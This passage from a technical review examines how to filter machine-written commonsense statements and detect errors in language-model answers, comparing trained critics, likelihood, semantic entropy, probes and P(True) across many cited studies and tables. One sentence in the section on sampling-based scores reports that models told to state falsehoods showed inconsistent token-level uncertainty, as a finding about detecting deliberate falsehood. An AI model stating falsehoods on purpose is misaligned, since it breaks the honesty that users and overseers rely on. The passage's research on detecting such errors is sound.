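West and colleagues also compared triples from four sources: Curie, the smaller GPT-3 version that generated the inferences in their main collection; GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters; T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters; and people. For each source, they trained a critic on 1,400 labels and tested it on 300 other triples. The table shows the precision in percent.

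| Retained share | GPT-3 Curie | GPT-J | T5-11B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.3 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 84.0 |
| 90% | 81.5 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 86.3 |
| 80% | 85.0 | 81.7 | 70.8 | 87.9 |
| 70% | 86.2 | 83.8 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 60% | 88.3 | 86.7 | 79.4 | 88.3 |
| 50% | 90.7 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.7 |
| 40% | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| 30% | 90.0 | 87.8 | 92.2 | 90.0 |
| 20% | 98.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
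| 10% | 100.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 |

Before filtering, the best source is almost 20 percentage points more precise than the worst. When the filter keeps only 30% of each source's statements, all four have a precision near 90%. West and colleagues conclude that a cheap model could write a much larger collection and a strict filter could bring it up to standard. For example, generating about 3.3 million triples and keeping 30% would leave about a million.

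Precision rises by 27.5 points between the top row and the 30% row for T5-11B, 16.1 for GPT-J, 10.7 for GPT-3 and 6.0 for the human-written triples. The gains are larger mostly where there were more errors to remove. Converting the percentages at a retained share of 50% back into counts shows this.

| Source | Valid before filtering (of 300) | Valid after filtering (of 150) | Invalid removed |
|---|---|---|---|
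| T5-11B | 194 | 127 | 83 of 106 (78%) |
| GPT-J | 215 | 132 | 67 of 85 (79%) |
| GPT-3 Curie | 238 | 136 | 48 of 62 (77%) |
| People | 252 | 133 | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The critics removed nearly the same proportion of invalid triples from all three models. Discarding half of the triples at random would have removed about 50% of the invalid ones. T5-11B had the most invalid triples, so removing 78% of them raised its precision the most. Its test set may also have been unusually bad. When three judges rated 1,000 triples from each model, they accepted 71.7% of T5-11B's, about the same as GPT-J's 72.0%. The 64.7% in the table therefore probably understates T5-11B's original precision and exaggerates its gain.

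A weak generator may also make errors that are easier to recognize. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 language models, each of which solved problems and judged the others' solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their solutions showed few obvious signs of error.

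Filtering improved precision substantially. On a set of 181 fairly easy problems, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was 2.5 points. The gains were largest for weak-to-middling generators, not for the very weakest. These judges were prompted models rather than trained critics, and the triples are a different task, but the human-written triples fit the pattern, since errors were rarer and harder to find in them than in triples from the other three sources.

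### Why three of the curves level off

The precision curves for GPT-J, T5-11B and people stop rising at around 90%. The labels may explain this plateau, which could otherwise mean that a tenth of the top-ranked triples are invalid and the critics can't detect them.

Only one judge labeled each test triple in this comparison, and single votes are so noisy that even a filter that matched the majority perfectly would have a measured precision of only about 94% on GPT-3's triples. The same noise would affect the human-written triples most. If single judges also wrongly reject about 5% of all human-written triples, those mistakes make up nearly a third of the 16% labeled invalid, and no critic could learn to find them.

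The main evaluation supports this explanation. It used three judges per triple, and precision reached 96.4% when 38% of triples were kept, compared with 91.7% at 40% for GPT-3 in the four-source comparison. But the main critic was also trained on 8,000 labels instead of 1,400, so the noisy test labels may not explain the whole difference.

### Thirty statements at the end of the curve

GPT-3 is the exception, with a curve that climbs to 100%. West and colleagues take this as support for choosing it. But 10% of a 300-triple test set is only 30 triples, so the 100% means 30 out of 30, and the 90% for GPT-J and for people means 27 out of 30.

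The usual standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a precision of 90%, this gives:

| Retained share | Test triples left | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 60 | 3.9 points |
| 10% | 30 | 5.5 points |

For GPT-3's 30 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the precision is certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns about this failure on small test sets and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. When all n items are valid, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84). For 30 items that is 89%, so GPT-3's true precision at this cut-off could plausibly be from 89% to 100%. The interval for 27 out of 30 is 74% to 97%.

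The two intervals overlap a good deal. If GPT-3's top triples and the human-written ones were equally good, there would still be a 24% chance that all three invalid triples among the combined 60 came from the same source. GPT-3's 59 out of 60 at a retained share of 20% is not independent evidence, because those 60 triples include the same 30 top triples.

In GPT-3's ranking, the first 60 triples include one invalid triple, the next 30 include eight, and the 30 after those include one. Such an uneven pattern is unlikely to be systematic, so the jump from 90.0% to 98.3% between the 30% and 20% rows is probably mostly luck. The upper half of the four-source table is more reliable, and so is the main evaluation, where the standard error at the strictest cut-off is about half a percentage point.

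### Filtering newer models' answers

A strict filter can also leave nothing, which matters little for a collection of millions but is a problem when each question needs an answer. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini answer questions using retrieved Wikipedia passages. They split the answers into separate claims and scored each claim by its similarity to the passages. They then used labeled examples to set the cut-off so that, in at least 95% of answers, the evidence would support every remaining claim.

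The filtered answers met that target, at 95.8% to 97.2% depending on the model and dataset, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the share of non-empty answers alongside the measured factuality.

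A much newer generator did not make the trade-off cheaper. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, ran a similar test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, letting each model decide what to search for. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 17% of GPT-6 Luna's answers still contained something after filtering, and 89% of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers as successes turns this into about 98%:

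0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 = 0.98

The filter kept 11% of GPT-6 Luna's claims on that dataset and 12% of Llama's. Each experiment used only 60 questions, and each model judged its own claims, so these results are weak evidence of which model is more reliable. The score may also be a reason the filter removed so many claims, since a false claim can closely resemble a passage on the same subject. A critic trained on labeled claims might have kept far more.

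Another way to get fewer statements is to ask for fewer. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 language models to list everything they knew about various subjects as triples, and checked the results against Wikipedia and web pages. No model had both high precision and high recall (the share of the facts in those sources that a model listed). GPT-5 Nano reached 92.8% precision with 8.9% recall, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 64.0% precision with 34.9% recall.

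Changing the number of triples requested moved individual models only a short way along this trade-off. When GPT-5.4 was asked for more triples, its recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4% and its precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%. Asking for fewer therefore raised precision by about 5 to 7 points but lost a quarter of the recall. The critic raised the precision of the GPT-3 triples by 13 points and lost a fifth of the recall. The two collections are too different for a close comparison, but the critic's larger gain suggests that generating many statements and filtering them can work better than asking for only a few.

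### Does a strict filter keep only safe statements?

A filter could raise precision by keeping many versions of the same safe statement. West and colleagues checked for this by counting distinct triples. For each event and relation, they removed near-copies until every remaining inference scored below 0.5 against the rest on BLEU, a measure of shared words and word pairs.

| Triples kept | Distinct triples | Distinct share |
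|---|---|---|
| 6.5M | 4.38M | 68% |
| 5.1M | 3.68M | 72% |
| 4.4M | 3.25M | 74% |
| 3.0M | 2.33M | 78% |
| 2.5M | 2.00M | 80% |

The number of distinct triples fell by more than half, but they made up a larger share of the triples that remained, which surprised the researchers. They tentatively suggest that the critic detects sentence structures that GPT-3 reuses in inconsistent statements. If so, the critic would remove both errors and repetition.

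The rise may simply result from having smaller groups. The measure counts near-copies only among inferences for the same event and relation, so removing inferences from a group leaves fewer near-copies to find. The unfiltered collection has between five and six inferences per group. For example, a group of six might contain two pairs of near-copies, so that four of the six (67%) are distinct. If a filter keeps a random 38% of such inferences, an average of 2.28 survive. At least one member of a given pair survives 62% of the time, so the expected number of distinct inferences is 2 × 0.62 + 2 × 0.38 = 2.0. The distinct share is then about 87%, even though the filter selects inferences at random.

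The critic doesn't discard triples at random. If it rejected whole events along with all their inferences, the distinct share wouldn't change. The critic responds strongly to the event, so it probably does some of this, and the observed 80% lies between the shares expected from random discarding and from rejecting whole events. The result is good evidence that the critic doesn't keep mainly near-copies, but weak evidence that it prefers varied statements. Counting the distinct triples in a random selection of 2.5 million would have shown how much of the rise came simply from keeping fewer triples.

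Bhagavatula and colleagues measured diversity with a method that ecologists use to count animals. They drew two random samples, each 30% of I2D2's collection, and counted how many statements in the second closely matched one in the first. Fewer matches imply more distinct statements. For example, two samples of 30 statements with 10 matches give an estimate of 31 × 31 / 11 − 1, or about 86. They report higher estimates per concept for the best cuts of the collection. If that means higher than for looser cuts, the filter can't have added variety, because a stricter cut only removes statements. The average may have risen because concepts with few good statements dropped out of it.

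Neither method detects inferences repeated across different events or concepts. If a filter kept "X feels happy" for thousands of events, both methods would count each copy as distinct. This could well happen with the GPT-3 triples about feelings, which reuse a small set of inferences.

Filtering can also change which subjects a collection covers. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) reports that machine-written instructions scored higher on some topics than on others, so a single cut-off shifted the mix of topics. *FaithLens* (2025), which trains a detector of unsupported claims, adds a step that groups similar examples and preserves variety among the groups, because filtering only for correct labels could leave the data concentrated on a few tasks and types of error. A strict cut-off on the GPT-3 triples could similarly keep most of those about feelings and remove most of those about obstacles, even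 while the share of distinct triples rose.

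## Does likelihood track correctness in post-trained and reasoning models?

After pretraining, most language models go through post-training, which turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model still learns to predict text, but from examples of good answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning often follows, where the model writes answers, a person or program rates them, and training raises the probability of answers like the highly rated ones. After that, the probability the model assigns to a text no longer describes how often people write it.

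### What a reward does to a probability

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and in cases that look the same to the model, answer A is right 60% of the time. If the model gives A a probability q, its average loss in pretraining is

−0.6 · log q − 0.4 · log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.6, so pretraining pushes the model toward the true frequency. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

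0.6 · q + 0.4 · (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 · q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so reward is highest when the model always answers A. The model then assigns probability 1 to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

Training rarely goes that far, partly because developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Rewards can also favor qualities unrelated to truth, such as a polite tone. Chat models often begin answers with "Certainly" or "Sure", and the probabilities of such words affect the likelihood of the whole answer.

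### Calibration over meanings

Even before post-training, a model's likelihood applies to one wording of a claim, not to the claim itself. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models, which have only been pretrained, are nevertheless calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They had a model answer each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right as often as its semantic confidence predicts, for example on 70% of the questions where that confidence is 70%.

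Nothing in pretraining asks for this directly, but Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some group of questions and is right on only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every wording of its most common answer by 0.6/0.7, and the probability of everything else by 0.4/0.3. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the average loss changes by

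−0.6 · log(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 · log(0.4/0.3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

An adjustment of this kind would therefore have lowered the miscalibrated model's loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would lower its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn. They have only partial proofs of this assumption, which is much like the one Kalai and colleagues make. The argument therefore depends on when this adjustment is easy to learn. To make all the Paris-type answers less probable, a model has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written any of the answer. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up at Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates throughout the answer, the adjustment takes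 only a small additional computation.

This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning can break the calibration, because the argument depends on the pretraining loss. Chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can also break it, because at the first token the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation.

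### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two math datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual-question datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for math only, with chain-of-thought.

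Nearly all of the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. The table shows the calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Version and answer style | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
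| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain-of-thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is suspiciously large. A model can reach it only by repeating the same answer almost every time and being wrong almost every time. The answer format may partly explain it, because Qwen models sometimes began to reason when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded responses that were too long. The errors for full sentences are smaller but still far above those of the base models.

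Chain-of-thought made the base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them. If 30 of 50 attempts give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, semantic confidence is only 60% even though the most common answer is correct.

In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the answers that raters preferred. This suggests that preference optimization is the step that worsens calibration. That fits the theory, because preference optimization drops the pretraining loss that supervised fine-tuning keeps, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

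The researchers also tested the idea that calibration requires a model to predict its own answers. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. Calibration was worst where the add-ons predicted poorly, mainly when the models used chain-of-thought.

The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues mention TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where models could well be miscalibrated. Semantic confidence is measured across many sampled answers, so good semantic calibration doesn't mean that the likelihood of a single sentence is a good filter.

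### How overconfident are post-trained models?

Chat models normally receive text in a format that marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. This format may cause some of the overconfidence that researchers attribute to post-training. To separate the effects of the chat format and post-training, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models and their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They gave the post-trained versions the questions both as plain text and in the chat format, and used the probabilities of the letters A to D as the models' confidence.

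| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain text | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base to chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% to 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% to 74% |

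Post-training raised the average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format raised it further to 0.22. Most of the increase therefore came from post-training. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, with an ECE of 0.42, the same as a model that was right 58% of the time and completely certain of every answer.

The researchers then showed models the same answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Because the answers were identical, their correctness can't explain the difference. Presenting an answer as the user's made the models better calibrated without further training.

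### Overconfident scores can still rank well

A filter with a tuned cut-off uses only the order of the scores, and overconfidence doesn't necessarily change that order. For example, Vera was overconfident, but correcting this didn't change its ranking. Post-training makes the ranking worse if it pushes most probabilities so close to 100% that they barely differ, or if it raises the probabilities of some answers more than others for reasons unrelated to truth.

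*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) measured ranking and calibration for 16 scores, and the two often disagreed. On TriviaQA, perplexity ranked Qwen3 4B's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but was very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.60. (Perplexity isn't a probability, so its ECE also depends on how researchers convert it into one.) For Llama 3.2 3B, the average entropy of the model's predictions was very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.06, but had an AUROC of only 0.59. The first score would be the better choice for a filter, despite its poor calibration.

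Scores that are well calibrated but rank answers poorly can still be used to estimate the share of answers that are correct. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was right from statistics of the model's token probabilities, then averaged the predictions over each benchmark. After training on two benchmarks, the classifier for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini estimated the model's accuracy on eight others with an average error of 3 percentage points. Across models, these averages could be accurate even when the classifier barely separated right answers from wrong ones, because errors on individual answers cancel out.

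### Semantic entropy and its relatives

The main label-free alternative to likelihood is to sample several answers and measure how much they agree. Semantic entropy is the best-known score of this kind. A second model groups the answers by meaning, usually by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. With p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities of the groups, the score is

H = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

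The probabilities can come from the share of samples in each group or from adding up the likelihoods of the answers in it.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with eight different wordings of "Canberra" and two of "Sydney". The two meanings have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten answers had named different cities, it would be 2.30. The likelihood of a single answer may not show this difference, because each wording of "Canberra" might have a probability of only 0.1, the same as each city would have if the model were guessing among ten cities.

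Other scores use the same samples without sorting them into groups. One of these, which Ou and colleagues call Deg, is 1 minus the average similarity between answers. If similarity is 1 for pairs of answers with the same meaning and 0 for all other pairs, the example has a Deg of 1 − (8² + 2²)/10² = 0.32.

Semantic entropy and Deg both score the question, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same score in this example, but a filter has to keep one and discard the other. A simple remedy is to compare each answer with the other nine samples. "Canberra" agrees with seven of them and "Sydney" with one. For a collection of finished statements, someone first has to turn each statement into a question or an unfinished sentence. Sampling ten answers for each of West and colleagues' 6.46 million statements would also mean generating about 65 million answers.

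Agreement among a model's answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If it always answers that bats are blind, semantic entropy is zero. Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of deliberate falsehoods. Researchers reported in July 2026 that telling models to state falsehoods raised token-level uncertainty in some models and lowered it in others.

### Results on trivia, misconceptions and mathematics

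TruthfulQA is a good dataset for finding failures of likelihood because its wrong answers are often popular. *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion* (Dey, Merugu and Kaveri, 2025) compared perplexity with semantic entropy on six mostly older models.

| Model | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| OPT 13B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.68 | 0.72 |
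| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Mistral v3 7B | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Across models, perplexity ranged from quite good to no better than guessing. Semantic entropy was at most slightly worse than perplexity, and it was much better on the two models where perplexity was weakest. The misconceptions evidently didn't make likelihood useless for most of these models.

Ou and colleagues tested newer small models on several tasks. Here sequence probability means the likelihood of the whole answer given the question, so it ranks answers in the same order as summed NLL.

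| Task and model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
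| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

On TriviaQA, sampling was far better than sequence probability for the two Llama models, but sequence probability was better by about 9 points for Qwen3 4B. The reason is unclear, and a user would have to test both scores on labeled answers to find out which works better for a given model.

The GSM8K results are much less reliable because the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and got few problems right, so the uncertainties are roughly 3 to 6 points. Even so, no score in the table did well. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, perplexity was the best of the four scores for both Qwen3 models, but its AUROC was only 0.64 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger.

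When Ou and colleagues averaged the ranks of the 16 scores over the Qwen and Llama models and seven measures of quality, Deg and a close relative came first. Sequence probability, which requires no extra samples, came next, ahead of semantic entropy. The seven measures include calibration as well as ranking, so the result matters less for a filter than the average suggests.

### Several right answers

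An answer can have low probability because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it could give several correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates these cases with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second can be answered correctly in several ways, such as by naming either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks information needed to answer it, as in "When was that building constructed?" A GPT-5 judge graded the answers of five post-trained models and agreed with human labels at least 98% of the time.

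| Model | One right answer: sequence probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Several right answers: sequence probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
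| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

On questions with one right answer, sequence probability has an average AUROC of 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.79. Evidently, likelihood still tracks correctness after post-training, and the extra samples that semantic entropy requires add little for short factual answers. The figures for GPT-4.1 are the least certain because it answered 95% of these questions correctly, leaving only 28 wrong answers and a standard error of about 0.05 in its AUROC.

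For the two largest models, every score works worse on questions with several right answers. If a model divides its probability evenly among N valid answers, each has probability 1/N and a summed NLL of log N. With four valid answers, each has a probability of 25%, the same as a guess among four possibilities when only one is right. Semantic entropy has the same problem because the valid answers differ in meaning and fall into separate groups.

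*Why Don't You Know?* suggests that smaller models are much less affected by this because they may have learned only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it. If so, likelihood becomes a worse filter as models learn more. This is a serious concern for collections of general statements. A prompt such as "A bicycle has", from the I2D2 experiments, has many true completions, so it is much more like the questions with several right answers than like trivia.

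More elaborate scores can degrade more when a question has several right answers. Semantic density weights sampled answers by their probability and by how close they are in meaning to the model's main answer. On questions with one right answer, it had an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, well above sequence probability. On questions with several, it did worse than sequence probability for all five models.

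### Questions with missing information

Unclear questions cause the opposite error. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and three of the five never did. They usually picked one interpretation and answered with more apparent confidence than they had in their wrong answers to clear questions. A model that always assumes the question is about the same building will give the same date each time, so the answer's likelihood and the agreement among samples can both be high.

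*Why Don't You Know?* counts any definite answer to such a question as wrong. When the researchers mixed these questions with ones that have a single right answer, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.73 for sequence probability and from 0.79 to 0.74 for semantic entropy. With all three kinds of question, the averages were 0.71 and 0.72. This should be less of a problem in a collection of self-contained statements, but generated text often contains phrases such as "that year" whose meaning depends on missing context.

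### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, which changes what likelihood measures. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared summed and averaged NLL on three sets of math problems, using Phi-3.5-mini and GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Model and score | MATH | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, summed NLL | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
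| Phi-3.5-mini, NLL per token | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, summed NLL | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, NLL per token | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

For GPT-OSS on GSM8K, NLL per token ranked a wrong response above a right one in two thirds of pairs, but summed NLL ranked the responses well on all three sets. Averaging over tokens removes an unfair length penalty for short statements. In these responses, though, length seems to help separate right from wrong, because models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them.

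Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 400 tokens with an average NLL of 0.30, and fails at a hard one after 1,600 tokens with an average of 0.25. Summed NLL (120 versus 400) correctly ranks the first response higher, but average NLL ranks it lower. Ranking the shorter response higher would also give the right order in this example.

The experimental setup may have exaggerated the effect. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model that reaches such a limit often hasn't given a final answer yet. Those responses would be wrong and among the longest. Much of summed NLL's high AUROC could then come from unfinished responses, which a filter can catch without using probabilities.

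Users can't compute likelihood for some newer reasoning models. OpenAI doesn't reveal token probabilities for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, so *Why Don't You Know?* could test only methods that score answers from their text. It rates these methods on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. On questions with one right answer, the best method based on agreement between samples rated 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for GPT-5.6. On all three kinds of question together, the best such methods rated 0.39 and 0.28.

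## Can prompted models and newer verifiers replace a critic trained on human labels?

Newer detectors mostly replace human verdicts with something cheaper, such as the model's own rating of a statement, an answer key, a program that checks results, or labels from a stronger model that can search the web. Many rank answers much better than likelihood does. But researchers have rarely tested them on everyday statements judged by people, so it is less clear whether they could replace a critic for those statements.

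### Asking the model, or reading its hidden states

The alternative that needs the least supervision is to ask a language model whether a statement is correct. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which presents the model with a statement and two options, (A) correct and (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B, so the method is almost the same as the yes-or-no question that Liu and colleagues put to GPT-3.5. Haller and colleagues, who followed the original method, put only six solved examples in the prompt.

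A probe needs more labels. It is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes for every token, to predict whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the hidden state of each statement's last token. The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, using learned weights, and the non-linear probe is a small neural network. The labels came from existing datasets and answer keys, so nobody had to judge statements for the study.

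On True-False, a set of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, P(True) and both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then made the statements look less like ordinary text by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*. They plotted the AUROC for each version against its average perplexity and fitted a line. The slope was −0.64 for P(True) and −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes, so all three methods got worse as the text became less familiar, and P(True) declined fastest. (The slopes are useful mainly for comparison. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't be below −1, and some of theirs are as low as −5.30.)

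The probes performed worse even though the researchers retrained them on each altered version, so unfamiliarity with typos doesn't fully explain the decline. The hidden states themselves separated true statements from false ones less clearly.

Two of the changes had unexpected effects. Translation lowered the AUROC a lot without measurably raising perplexity, so a statement in another language can have low perplexity and still be hard to judge. Negating the statements, which reverses their truth, hardly affected the probes but noticeably hurt P(True). Negation also hurt Vera, but Vera had not been retrained on negated statements.

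Haller and colleagues tested whether perplexity measures familiarity, using the open model OLMo 7B and its public training text, Dolma. For each version of True-False, they counted how often its six-token sequences appear in Dolma, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. The correlation with average perplexity was −0.69, so versions with more common sequences tended to have lower perplexity. This directly supports the idea that likelihood measures how typical a text is. But the correlation is based on only 12 versions of one dataset, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Much of the variation also comes from deliberate damage to the text, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary statements that differ only in how common they are.

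These results are less worrying for a filter of machine-written statements, which will seldom encounter typos or Yoda's word order. Unfamiliar subjects may not be a problem either. On MMLU, the non-linear probe was fairly robust on electrical engineering, which has high perplexity, but declined sharply on American history, which the training text covers well. The main risk is probably unusual phrasing, which lowers a true statement's likelihood and can also make P(True) and probes less reliable. Adding either of them to a likelihood filter may therefore do little to stop it from rejecting true statements that are oddly worded.

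### Detecting errors in models' own answers

An AUROC of 0.96 on simple prepared statements doesn't carry over to text that models generate. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on responses that four models wrote for 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labeled each response as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers. The table shows the average AUROC on question answering. "Stated confidence" is the confidence a model reports in words, and the probe is non-linear and trained on labeled responses.

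| Model | Perplexity | Stated confidence | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

P(True) did better than perplexity for the Qwen models and worse for the Llama models, a much weaker result than the ten-point gain in accuracy from asking GPT-3.5 directly. One difference is that GPT-3.5 was judging answers from a benchmark, while the Qwen and Llama models were judging their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Stated confidence did worst for all four models, but it works when a company hides token probabilities.

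The probe was best or tied for best of the four methods, but its lead varied by task. For responses that call software tools, it scored 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.83 for perplexity. For news summaries, none of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70 with any model.

Small differences in these results are not very reliable. For Qwen3 8B, perplexity and an entropy-based score match to two decimal places in four of the eight task categories, which looks like a copying error. No detector has an average below 0.50, although many are barely above it. Weak detectors should sometimes fall below 0.50 by chance, so the researchers may have chosen the direction of some scores after seeing the results.

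### Invented details in long answers

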